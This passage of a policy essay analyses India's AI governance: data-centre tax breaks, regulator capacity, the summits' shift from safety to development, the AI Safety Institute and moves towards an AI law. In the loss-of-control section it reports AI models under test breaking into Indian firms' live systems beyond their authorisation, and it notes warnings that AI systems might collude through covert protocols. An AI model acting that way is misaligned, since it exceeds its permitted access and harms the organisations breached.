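In its subheading, National Herald accuses the government of giving technology firms tax breaks without a framework to hold them accountable. Haksar does not explain the tax breaks in the article. The main one came in the budget of 1 February 2026, two weeks before the summit, and exempts some foreign cloud companies from Indian tax on some of their income for 21 years.

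Suppose an American cloud company uses servers in Visakhapatnam to serve a bank in Germany. The cloud company buys the data centre service from an Indian company, which may be its own subsidiary.

1. The American company pays no Indian tax on what the German bank pays it.
2. The Indian data centre company pays tax on its profit. If it is a subsidiary, it can declare a profit of 15 per cent of its costs, and the tax authorities will accept that without a detailed check.
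3. If the American company also wants Indian customers, it must sell through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual.

The government must approve the foreign company, and MeitY must approve the data centre. PIB explains that investors want certainty because data centres need a lot of money at the start and take years to pay off. Without the exemption, a foreign company might fear that having its servers in India would expose its worldwide income to Indian tax. If it chose Singapore instead, India would still collect nothing from the German contract and would also lose the tax on the data centre.

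That argument holds only if the tax break changes where companies build. BasisPoint Insight's *We Don't Need No Data-Centre Coddling* argues that companies were already coming, and that data centres create few major jobs apart from construction. The timing supports the first point, since Google announced its $15 billion investment in October 2025 and Microsoft its $17.5 billion in December, both before the budget. The exemption may still attract later projects or enlarge these two, but the government has not shown how much of the investment depends on it.

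Supporters of the tax exemption also cite national security. NDTV's *21-Year Tax Holiday, Rs 2,000 Crore Safe Harbour* gives an estimate that 95 per cent of Indians' data is processed or stored abroad. The exemption does little to change this directly, because it covers services to customers outside India. It would help Indian users only if the extra data centres made local storage cheaper for everyone.

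Haksar is right that the government asked for too little in return. The published conditions cover who owns the data centre and who sells the service, but not water, clean power or the safety of the AI systems that run there. Because MeitY has to approve each data centre, it can ask for more, and companies seeking a 21-year exemption have good reason to agree.

### Officials, hospitals and schools

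Critics who doubt the government's capacity to supervise AI can quote its own experts. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* state that many officials and regulators lack the "technical grounding" to judge AI systems before buying them, control their risks or supervise their use. They also list "constraints on regulatory capacity" among the reasons for coordinating agencies' work. The admission is awkward because the drafting committee's case against a separate AI law relied on those same regulators enforcing existing laws.

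The committee proposed training in response, but did not say how many people needed it, who would fund it or when it should be completed. The government's figures on skills mostly cover students: 500 doctoral fellows, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. Some of them may later work for a regulator, though private companies will usually pay them more. The mission's budget includes Rs 20 crore for "Safe & Trusted AI", which is about 0.2% of the total and less than a quarter of the amount for overheads and contingencies.

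Meanwhile, public bodies are adopting AI quickly. IANS reported that the mission had approved 190 projects for subsidised computing by March 2026, and that 78 of them were with government entities, more than with any other group. By August, public institutions had deployed 20 systems from the mission's competitions.

Haksar doubts that the guidelines can work in healthcare and education when the institutions there "are not equipped to deal with AI". She cites the Galgotias University robot dog, but one private university's false boast is weak evidence about Indian education. Better evidence comes from the committee, which found that adoption was uneven in healthcare, education and public services because they lacked infrastructure and resources.

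But the committee was describing institutions that struggle to use AI at all, while Haksar is worried about those that will use it badly. Faster computers solve only the first problem. A district hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays also needs someone to ask whether the vendor tested it on similar patients and machines, and to notice if it starts missing cases of tuberculosis.

The government replies that sectoral regulators know their own fields best. This is plausible for the Reserve Bank, which has money, staff and its own AI principles, but less so for a state education department or a district hospital.

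### The IndiGo analogy

The Federal warns that a dominant AI company could defy a regulator, as it says IndiGo did when it cancelled thousands of flights in December 2025. The airline had known about the new limits on pilots' duty hours for almost two years, but it did not have enough pilots to keep to its timetable when the stricter ones took effect in November.

The Federal writes that IndiGo "chose" to ground the flights, as if to defy the regulator, but the official inquiry later blamed overstretched schedules and poor preparation. The regulator's response supports the analogy better than The Federal's wording does. It temporarily exempted IndiGo from some of the new limits to avoid stranding even more passengers. It also cut the airline's schedule by a tenth and later fined it about Rs 22 crore, a trivial sum for a company with annual revenue of more than Rs 80,000 crore. Even if the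 law allows it, a regulator cannot credibly threaten to shut down a company that the public cannot do without.

This is a problem for critics who see a binding AI law as the main remedy. The duty-hour rules were binding, a specialist regulator enforced them, and IndiGo needed the regulator's permission to fly. The regulator could have used the long notice period to check whether the airline was hiring enough pilots. An AI regulator would likewise have to check companies' preparations well before a deadline, and would need engineers to do so.

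The analogy also has limits. IndiGo's rivals could not find hundreds of spare aircraft and crews in a week, but a business that uses one company's chatbot can often switch to another's quickly. The Federal gives no evidence that any AI company has a share of the Indian market like IndiGo's 65 per cent. It points to heavy investment by India's largest corporations, and the mission's GPU suppliers do include Reliance and Tata group companies, but they also include smaller firms such as E2E Networks. The government presents subsidised computing as a way to stop a few companies from controlling AI.

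Cloud computing is the closest parallel. A hospital group that has built its records, payments and AI tools around one provider's systems could take months to leave. A foreign provider might also be harder to discipline than IndiGo, whose aircraft, staff and customers are mostly in India.

### Does India need its own frontier models?

The Federal ends by asking whether India can shape AI governance without being a major AI producer. India does not build large airliners either, but its aviation regulator decides which ones may fly there and who may fly them. Most of the harms in this dispute come from particular uses of AI, such as a welfare database that merges two people's records or a recruitment tool that scores applicants lower for having Dalit surnames. An inspector can test such systems without knowing how to build a frontier model.

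Having its own frontier model would help India regulate AI in some ways. Engineers who have trained one know better what to ask a foreign developer, and a government can more easily inspect a domestic developer's training data and safety tests. Countries with their own models also have more influence over international standards. To address dangers in the models themselves, such as help with cyberattacks, a regulator needs early access to the most capable systems, but it can get that access without a domestic developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American companies' models before release by agreement with them, and India's large market gives it some bargaining power to ask for the same.

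The plan to lead in applications makes supervision more important because it would put AI into many more farms, clinics and classrooms, often using models that Indian officials did not see being built. The committee noted that safety testing takes computing power. India has spare capacity, since in early 2026 users were running fewer than a quarter of the GPUs that suppliers had committed to the mission. Regulators could use some of the rest to test high-risk systems if they had the legal power to demand access and staff who could design the tests.

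## From AI safety to AI for development

Britain's testing of frontier models grew out of the first AI summit, in 2023, which was about safety. By the time the series reached New Delhi, the organisers had changed the subject to "impact". The critics' fourth charge is that the Indian government put AI for development ahead of AI safety. People in this dispute use "safety" for three different aims:

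1. Frontier safety: preventing a catastrophe caused by the most capable models, for example one that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control.
2. Everyday safety: preventing ordinary harm to users and bystanders, such as wrong medical advice or a deepfake.
3. Rights: protecting people from surveillance, discrimination and wrongful exclusion, often by the state.

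A government can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, police could use an accurate, secure facial recognition system on protesters and still violate their rights.

The charge is mostly right about the summit, whose declaration left out frontier safety and rights almost completely, though companies made one promise there that could reduce everyday harm. It is less accurate about the guidelines, which deal mainly with everyday harm and include some sensible advice on the risk of losing control of AI systems, but contain little about rights.

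### Four summits

Britain held the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the dangers of frontier models. India, China and the United States signed its declaration. Governments and companies also agreed that states should test new models before release, and several countries set up AI safety institutes to do so.

In the Carnegie India collection that Singh introduced, Tejas Bharadwaj counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration:

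| Summit | References to AI safety | Signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | India, China, Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the leading AI powers |

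India did not join the leaders' declaration in Seoul but was one of 27 countries that joined a separate ministerial statement there, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute*. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the ministerial statement and the Bletchley declaration both endorsed safety institutes, and argued that India should have its own.

Word counts are a crude measure of policy, but governments were changing course in other ways too. The leaders' statement in Paris gave more space to sustainability, human rights and inclusion. Britain refused to sign it, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. The American vice-president told the summit to talk more about opportunities. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards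 and Innovation.

India therefore followed richer countries in moving away from the word "safety". But Britain and the United States kept much of their work on frontier safety, including testing models for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In New Delhi, frontier safety itself nearly disappeared from the agenda. India's approach is closer to that of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, which The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines* notes also puts AI infrastructure ahead of restrictions.

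### The New Delhi declaration

The organisers built the summit around the themes of People, Planet and Progress. "People" covered skills, jobs and languages that AI handles badly. "Planet" covered AI's energy use. "Progress" covered access to computing power, data and open models, so that poorer countries could build AI as well as buy it. One of the seven working groups, "Safe and Trusted AI", covered safety.

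It lost that place in the final text. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration titles the corresponding passage "Secure and Trusted AI" and does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "rights". The working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools for the Global South. The declaration welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons", presumably the same project renamed.

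The change of wording matters because "security" usually means protection against attackers. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, that is a safety problem even though nobody attacked the chatbot. The signatories came closest to discussing danger when they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

Negotiators had settled this wording before the summit opened. Officials in Brussels circulated a draft on 10 February that already had the "secure and trusted" passage and differed from the final text only in small corrections (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Bharadwaj writes that India did not push to include safety.

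The government had reason to be proud of the number of signatures. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported on 21 February that 88 countries and organisations had signed. An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration lists 89, and Bharadwaj gives 94, so some probably signed later. The signatories include the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, as well as China and Russia.

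But it's easier to get 94 signatures on a text that requires very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. The signatories only "take note" of most of the summit's new projects, a diplomatic phrase that commits nobody to anything. The American delegation also said in New Delhi that it strongly opposed any global governance of AI, so the United States would almost certainly have refused again to sign a declaration with firm duties.

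### What the companies promised

Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They made two promises:

- to publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity
- to improve the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures.

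The promise on usage data required little new work from the largest companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such studies in 2025. The promise on languages is more useful, and it is partly about safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers hardly tested, and a health chatbot that misunderstands a Bhojpuri speaker could cause serious harm.

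Neither promise deals with catastrophic risks. In Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Those commitments were voluntary too. The New Delhi summit did not cancel them, but it missed a chance to check whether the companies had kept them.

### What "Innovation over Restraint" would decide

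Critics see the third sutra as evidence that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* also moved away from safety. Its key sentence reads, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Just before it, the guidelines say that innovation should "maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm".

Suppose a district has 500 people with diabetes who will go blind without treatment, and no eye specialist. 100 of them travel to a city and get a diagnosis. A company offers an AI tool that checks photographs of the retina for damage. It caught 90 per cent of cases in a trial at city hospitals, but nobody has tested it with the cheaper cameras in rural clinics, where it might catch only 60 per cent.

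If the tool works as well as it did in the city, it will find 450 of the 500 patients. If it catches 60 per cent, it will find 300, which is still three times as many as now. But 40 of the 100 people who would have gone to a specialist could then stay at home because the tool gave them a false negative result, and they would lose their sight as a result.

A health regulator could approve the tool, refuse it until the company runs a rural trial, or allow a pilot in which specialists recheck some of the "healthy" results. The sutra doesn't help the regulator choose, because other things are not equal when each option helps and harms different numbers of people. The sentence about reducing harm supports the pilot, as does a later passage in which the committee wrote that high-risk uses in health or finance "may require additional safeguards".

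On a riskier reading of the sutra, a regulator with no evidence from rural clinics might treat unknown risks as zero, decide that other things were equal and approve the tool. Companies would then have less reason to run the trial, since missing evidence would count in their favour. The government's press office makes this reading more likely. Its February backgrounder, also called *India AI Governance Guidelines*, lists "innovation over restraint" as a priority of the guidelines among the key takeaways, but omits the condition that other things be equal.

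In this example, the law limits the damage from a bad reading of the sutra. India's medical device rules cover diagnostic software, so the company would normally need a licence however the sutra is read. Software that a school uses to identify weak pupils has no such regulator, so a careless reading could determine the outcome.

### Loss of control

The guidelines contain more about frontier risks than the critics usually acknowledge. The committee listed "loss of control" as one of six main categories of risk. It warned that advanced systems might "create covert protocols or collaborate with each other", which could spread disinformation or weaken security. It recommended three kinds of safeguards:

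- Human oversight: at critical decision points, a person should be able to review or override what the system produces before it does harm.
- Automatic limits: where people are too slow, as in high-speed share trading, engineers should build in circuit breakers that stop the system.
- Monitoring: operators in critical sectors should test systems regularly, keep audit trails (records of what a system did and when) and report problems.

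This advice suits an Indian power company that uses AI to manage its grid. It is less useful against a model that someone else is running. In October 2026, CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, announced that AI models had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read business records while being tested by their developers. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), the models "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks". None of the victims noticed the break-ins. CERT-In knew about them only because the developers volunteered the information, and it did not name the developers or the victims.

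The Indian organisations had not built or deployed these models, so human oversight on their side would not have helped. Audit trails might have shown the break-ins afterwards if anyone had known to look. CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule could not help either, because organisations cannot report intrusions they haven't noticed. The useful safeguards were those around the developers' tests, and India has no say over those under the guidelines.

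The case offers some support for the committee's faith in voluntary reporting, since the companies did come forward. But nobody outside the companies knows how many similar incidents they missed or chose not to disclose.

It also changes the meaning of the committee's advice that regulators give priority to "real and present harm", or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being. In November 2025, a regulator could have taken that advice as a reason to put off dealing with frontier models, but a year later those models had caused real and present harm in India.

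The government had already begun to take frontier models more seriously. In July, it was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, to test India's critical digital infrastructure, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Safety is also one of the announced subjects of the consultation paper on an AI law, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). MeitY cited developments in advanced models to explain the paper's delay, according to Hindustan Times.

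### The AI Safety Institute

India has an AI Safety Institute, at least formally. In late 2024, the government consulted people from industry, universities, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and structure, according to an answer in the upper house of Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Vaishnaw announced the institute at the end of January 2025, nine months before the guidelines came out.

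India's AI Safety Institute has a "hub and spoke" structure. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission and partner universities, research institutes and companies that take on individual projects. This structure is a cheap way to use expertise that India already has, such as research on bias in Indian languages. It works less well for urgent tests of a new model, which need a permanent team with secure computers and an agreement with the developer.

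The institute's budget is hard to find. The Takshashila Institution's figures have only one line for the whole IndiaAI Mission, which spent just Rs 19 crore in its first year, 2024–25. The institute's projects come under the mission's Rs 20 crore for "Safe & Trusted AI", while computing gets about 228 times as much. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India’s AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* also found that funding for governance remained limited while the mission spent heavily on computing.

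The institute's staff numbers are also hard to find. The drafting committee recommended that it receive "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat, which suggests that it had neither in November 2025.

The committee gave it a long list of proposed functions:

- testing AI systems and assessing their risks
- drafting standards and methods of evaluation
- advising regulators and companies, including on how existing laws apply to AI
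- training officials
- representing India in the international network of safety institutes.

None of these gives the institute the power to make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Britain's institute also relies mostly on companies' cooperation, but it has a large technical staff, and developers want its findings. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, whose company AiEnsured works on AI testing, argued in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) for an independent regulator "with actual teeth" that could require all three for high-risk and frontier systems. His company could gain from mandatory tests, but he is right that advice alone would not stop a dangerous release.

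The institute seems to have produced little by late 2026. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described its tools and frameworks as "being developed". Results from any tests of frontier models are hard to find. In August, researchers at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform that tests models on Indian languages, accents, legal reasoning and safety, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The platform is close to what the committee wanted from the institute, but the institute did not launch it. On 1 October, twenty months after Vaishnaw announced the institute, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

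### The critics' verdict on the summit

Most of the summit's critics were more worried about rights than about frontier models. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* accuses the organisers of having "papered over" the harm that facial recognition and automated welfare do in India. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, argued that talk of sovereignty, innovation and "democratisation" feeds a race for power and growth. She said civil society and the people affected were "woefully absent from the start".

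The declaration supports much of this. The New Delhi signatories didn't mention human rights, which the Paris leaders had at least discussed. The declaration's section on "social empowerment" covers giving people access to AI, but not how they could challenge a decision an AI system has made about them. But Guevara Rosas also thinks that all the AI summits have failed to produce binding protection for rights, which would mean that New Delhi continued an old failure and made it more visible.

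JURIST reports two similar complaints. A coalition of digital rights groups found that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots organisations' recommendations, such as transparency duties and independent oversight. The Internet Freedom Foundation wrote that the event "promises little more than spectacle". The word "promises" suggests that the foundation wrote this before knowing the results, so it is better evidence of low expectations than of what the summit achieved.

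The summit had plenty of spectacle. About 600,000 people attended, including the young crowds that worried Haksar, and companies announced more than $200 billion of investment. But the summit also produced some practical things, including the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of AI projects that have worked. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms that its developers are now trying out in Africa. The entry lists the money and staff a court would need to copy it.

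Haksar's priority, a legal framework before investment, is mainly about everyday harm and rights. Critics who say the summit neglected safety may want different things from India, such as a ban on predictive policing or tests of frontier models for cyberattack capabilities.

### The case for putting development first

Singh argues that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate aim of international cooperation and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. A farmer without an adviser or a patient without a doctor suffers harm now. If a useful tool arrives two years late because regulators wanted more certainty, the people who went without it are also harmed, and records of AI incidents rarely include that harm. In the retina example, some patients lose their sight with each month of delay.

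Supporters also argue that the early summits gave too much weight to the countries that build frontier models. Charukeshi Bhatt, another contributor to the Carnegie India collection, wants poorer communities to help decide how their languages enter AI systems, instead of merely appearing in the training data. A summit about the last stages of a model's development would offer them little. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) cites analysts who similarly think that adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than slowing frontier development.

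This is a good argument for adding development to the agenda, but a weaker one for removing frontier safety. Poorer countries can be harmed by frontier models they neither built nor bought, as happened in the break-ins in India, and they often have fewer specialists to repair the damage. They also have no vote in the decisions of the companies that build these models, which makes international meetings more valuable to them. Pankaj Saran, head of the Indian strategic think tank NatStrat, made this point a month before the summit in his foreword to its *India's AI Gambit*, writing that India "can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders".

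Putting development first does not explain why the declaration left out rights. Telangana's faulty welfare database deprived poor families of food, which was both a failure of development and a violation of rights.

The government denies that it has chosen between the two aims. On 19 February, the Press Information Bureau claimed that the IndiaAI Mission builds governance into AI "from the outset" and provides "structured oversight" of public-sector systems. But there was no binding duty to test those systems and the safety budget was small, so this was still largely an aspiration.

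### Where safety and development compete

AI safety and development often require the same work. Someone has to test a health chatbot in Tamil to find out whether it is safe for Tamil speakers, and the same test shows whether it is useful to them. Shruti Mittal and Singh suggest adding "failure stories" to the Global AI Impact Commons, about projects that harmed people or didn't work. A health ministry deciding what to buy would probably learn more from these than from another success story.

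AI safety and AI for development compete for time and money. A trial in rural clinics delays a tool that might save people's sight, and money spent on tests can't be spent on computing. The competition for money is mild in India for now because the mission has spent only a small part of its budget.

Safety and development also compete for India's bargaining power with AI companies. India was seeking $200 billion, including from companies it might have pressed about their safety tests, so it had an obvious reason to avoid confronting them.

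The hardest conflict is over open models, which anyone can download and change. The New Delhi signatories praised open-source AI because it is cheap and adaptable, and a foreign company can't switch it off. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open model if it helps people carry out cyberattacks, and users can remove its safeguards. CERT-In's October announcement also covered attackers who broke into Indian systems for money with freely available AI tools, in some cases within hours instead of days. For most models, the benefits of open access are probably worth the risk. But a government would want to know what the most capable models can do before their developers release them, and India's AI Safety Institute is not yet equipped to find out.

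## Government and industry responses, and the move towards an AI law

No minister or official appears to have answered Haksar or The Federal directly. In December 2025, two months before either article appeared, the government had defended in Parliament its preference for existing laws. Between June and October 2026 it came to support an AI law, Haksar's main demand, without mentioning the critics.

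### What industry said

Ashish Tulsankar, the AI entrepreneur whom The Federal interviewed, came closest to a direct reply. He placed India "in the middle", between the EU's strict law and the looser American mix of guidelines and standards. He was "mildly hopeful" but expected "uneven results", with strong effects in some places and weak ones in others for at least the next few years. He said that India had rolled out large digital systems before and that the guidelines connect to real laws and regulators. He saw weaknesses in the lack of a single strict law, the many voluntary measures, and the shortage of staff and money in smaller organisations.

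This is one businessman's forecast, and he gave no figures. But he had little to gain from admitting that many firms won't act until they are forced to. His point about small firms also complicates the case for a law. Making audits compulsory wouldn't make them affordable for a ten-person company, so a law would need to provide lighter duties or free testing tools for such companies.

Larger companies discussed regulation at the summit on 17 February in a session on putting AI policy into practice. The panel included Google, Elon Musk's xAI, the IT services company Wipro, a privacy think tank and Nasscom, the trade body for Indian software companies. According to *THE TALK* (2026), a daily bulletin from the Indian consumer policy group CUTS, the speakers covered red-teaming, independent evaluations, audit logs and the liability of businesses that deploy AI. The session concluded that "measurable,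 enforceable, and transparent governance mechanisms are essential".

"Enforceable" is a surprising word from a panel made up mostly of companies, because the guidelines themselves are not enforceable. But the bulletin contains no quotes, so the conclusion can't be treated as Nasscom's or Google's policy. The companies' interests also differ. Google and xAI develop models and would gain if liability fell on the businesses that use those models. Wipro installs AI for clients and would probably prefer developers to bear more of the liability. Nasscom has to represent a wide range of technology companies.

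OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have said little publicly about the guidelines. At the summit they made promises about usage data and languages, which Vaishnaw announced, according to MLex's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier Commitments at AI summit* (2026). Meta complained about takedown deadlines, which come from the IT Rules.

Indian trade bodies have less need to argue in public because Nasscom and two other trade bodies sit on the government's expert committee. Shivangi Nadkarni, who works for the IT company Persistent Systems, wrote in an April column for the IAPP that the committee's work would shape "what compliance requirements would apply". The committee has not published minutes, so outsiders cannot tell what the trade bodies are asking for.

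### February to August: from no law to a draft

The first sign of a change came in late April, when unnamed officials told Aryan they expected the new AI Governance and Economic Group to push for a legal framework. The framework would include "regulatory sandboxes" that AI products "must not overstep". The officials may have meant limits of some kind, since the sandboxes in the guidelines loosen the rules for firms testing new technology.

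Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India on 9 June that he saw "a requirement for a new law". His reason was that Parliament had passed the IT Act in 2000, long before today's AI systems existed. The Act's age is a good reason to replace it, but it doesn't explain the timing. The Act was just as outdated in December, when the government told Parliament that no general AI law was needed.

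S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, changed his position more gradually. In November 2025 he wanted to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to". On 3 July 2026 he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He added that officials could prepare a draft, but he could not say when a law would appear. Six days later he announced that the ministry would begin consulting interested groups and drafting the rules, according to Nadkarni's August column for the IAPP.

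Later in July, Krishnan said he wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules". IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI platforms "must follow" safeguards, but that regulation should not stifle innovation. The word "must" is an important change because the guidelines had left most safeguards to companies' choice. He also warned that designing the law would "take some time". On 4 August he still described the law as under consideration, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026).

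### The promised paper and its delay

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). His wording suggests the ministry may not have started writing the paper, even though Krishnan had announced drafting work in July.

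Vaishnaw used stronger language on 23 October at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. He said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that India should now have a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He promised the consultation paper "in the coming weeks". EconoTimes reports that he named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI rapidly, but proposed no specific duties for them. He also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

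By 6 December the paper was four weeks late. MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That announcement might justify a further delay, but it came too late to explain why the ministry missed its deadline in early November.

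The ministry's explanation is plausible. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that barely covered them. MeitY might reasonably want to avoid the same problem.

But models will keep improving, so the ministry could give the same reason for delay next year. A consultation paper also doesn't have to be final. MeitY could publish it now, ask how the law should treat new capabilities and issue a supplement later. Some duties, such as reporting serious incidents and keeping records of tests, hardly depend on what the latest models can do.

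Ordinary slowness may also be part of the explanation. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. The second was still not ready in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### What changed the government's mind?

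Vaishnaw did not explain the change in his October speech, as EconoTimes pointed out. The February criticism, deepfakes, foreign regulation and more capable models are all possible causes.

The case for crediting the critics with the move towards a law rests mainly on timing. They asked for binding rules in February, and the government began talking about a law within months. But other things also happened in those months, and the officials' stated concerns overlap little with the critics'. Amnesty International and the Internet Freedom Foundation were most worried about policing, surveillance and welfare. In the published accounts of his October speeches, Vaishnaw named none of these as a subject for the law.

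The government has given way to criticism before. In March 2024 it withdrew its permission requirement for AI models after what Carnegie Endowment calls "sharp criticism". But much of that criticism came from companies that wanted less regulation. The episode shows that MeitY can change course quickly under pressure from business. It is weaker evidence that a human rights lawyer or an advocacy group could persuade it to write a law.

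Deepfakes are the government's main example. Vaishnaw called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said they were becoming harder to recognise. Yet Krishnan said existing law had dealt adequately with early problems, including deepfakes. The government had tightened the IT Rules in February without a new Act, and was already proposing stricter labels the same way. A new Act could still give these rules a firmer legal basis, since some lawyers doubt that the IT Act lets MeitY regulate AI tools. Deepfakes therefore help explain what the government wants in the law, but they do not explain why it changed its mind in June.

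Foreign regulation probably made the change easier. Krishnan said in July that the United States had been the "loudest voice against AI regulation" but was now restricting access to certain frontier models. He added that India had exchanged notes with the EU and the members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain agreement. India wanted American investment, so it had a reason not to be much stricter than the United States, but this reason weakened once the United States began to regulate.

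New model capabilities, especially in cyberattacks, are the best-supported explanation for the move towards an AI law. In early June, the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to report gaps in their defences against frontier AI. On 5 June, one of its deputy governors confirmed that the Reserve Bank and other regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models, according to Nadkarni's July column for the IAPP. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is strong at hacking and available only to approved organisations. Vaishnaw called for a new law on 9 June.

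At a cybersecurity event held by the Confederation of Indian Industry on 3 July, Krishnan said that new threats might need a dedicated law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). The government's July talks about Project Glasswing suggest the same concern, and the break-ins that CERT-In disclosed in October gave it more reason to worry. MeitY's explanation for the late paper is also consistent with this concern.

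None of this proves that the new models caused the change. Officials were already discussing a legal framework in April, and the guidelines listed new laws as a long-term step. The most likely explanation is that the new models made the government act sooner on an option it had always left open. The critics may have helped make a law seem normal, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

### What the government wants in the law

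Since the paper is unpublished, Vaishnaw's speech of 8 October is the best guide to its contents. He named these subjects:

- safety in the use of AI
- deepfakes
- other harms to users, including psychological disorders
- cybersecurity
- training people in new skills
- making sure that no section of society is left behind.

Some items on the list need funding more than a law. Parliament can require companies to label deepfakes, but retraining workers mainly takes teachers and money. The list also omits much of what the critics wanted. In the published accounts, Vaishnaw did not mention compensation for victims, an independent regulator or limits on the state's use of AI.

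He said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. This could mean that the law will make companies liable, which would be a major change, or that the government will continue to trust them to regulate themselves.

Vaishnaw repeated that law alone cannot regulate AI and that India needs a "techno-legal solution". Such a solution works best where a computer can check whether someone has followed the rule. For example, an image generator can automatically label every picture. It works less well where the rule calls for judgement, such as whether a family is poor enough for subsidised food, because software can ensure that an official reviews the case but not that the review is careful.

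The government has not said whether it wants a separate AI Act or new chapters in a revised IT Act, a possibility Nadkarni raised in July. A revision has been under discussion for years. In 2023 MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Around the same time, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. The IT Act was still in force more than three years later, so a ministerial announcement is weak evidence that a law will follow soon.

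Either kind of law could settle whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary and so qualifies for immunity under Section 79. Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, asked the government this during the parliamentary session that began in July. Prasada, the junior minister, replied that it depends on the type of service and what the AI system does. That is probably correct under present law, but companies and their users must wait for a court ruling.

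### Should the law bind the state?

Pattanaik (2026) makes the fullest proposal in *From Guidelines to Law*, an opinion article published on 30 September. The article begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because Telangana's welfare software wrongly identified her late husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner with a similar name.

Pattanaik argues that an AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business, and that its content matters more than whether it passes. He would borrow the EU's risk-based design and learn from Europe's mistakes. He also wants Parliament to vote on the rules, because a single ministry can reverse its own rules as easily as it makes them. MeitY, for example, dropped its 2024 permission requirement in about two weeks. That quick reversal removed a bad rule, but it would be harmful to reverse a rule protecting welfare claimants as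 quickly.

He overstates when he calls the DPDP Act "up and running", since its main duties start in May 2027. He also overstates when he writes that no law required officials to look again at the widow's case. India's food security law did provide for complaints, but a family can complain only after it has lost its food.

A law that bound the state could have helped her at an earlier stage:

1. Before cancelling a ration card, the department tells the family that software has flagged it and gives the reason, in this case a car.
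2. An official checks the match, for example by comparing the address on the car's registration with the one on the ration card.
3. The family keeps its rice until the official decides.
4. If the department skips a step, an independent body can restore the ration and order it to make up what the family missed.

None of these steps requires officials to understand how the software works. The main costs are staff time and some food for households that turn out not to qualify. The fourth step would help the family more than a fine, which the department would pay out of public money.

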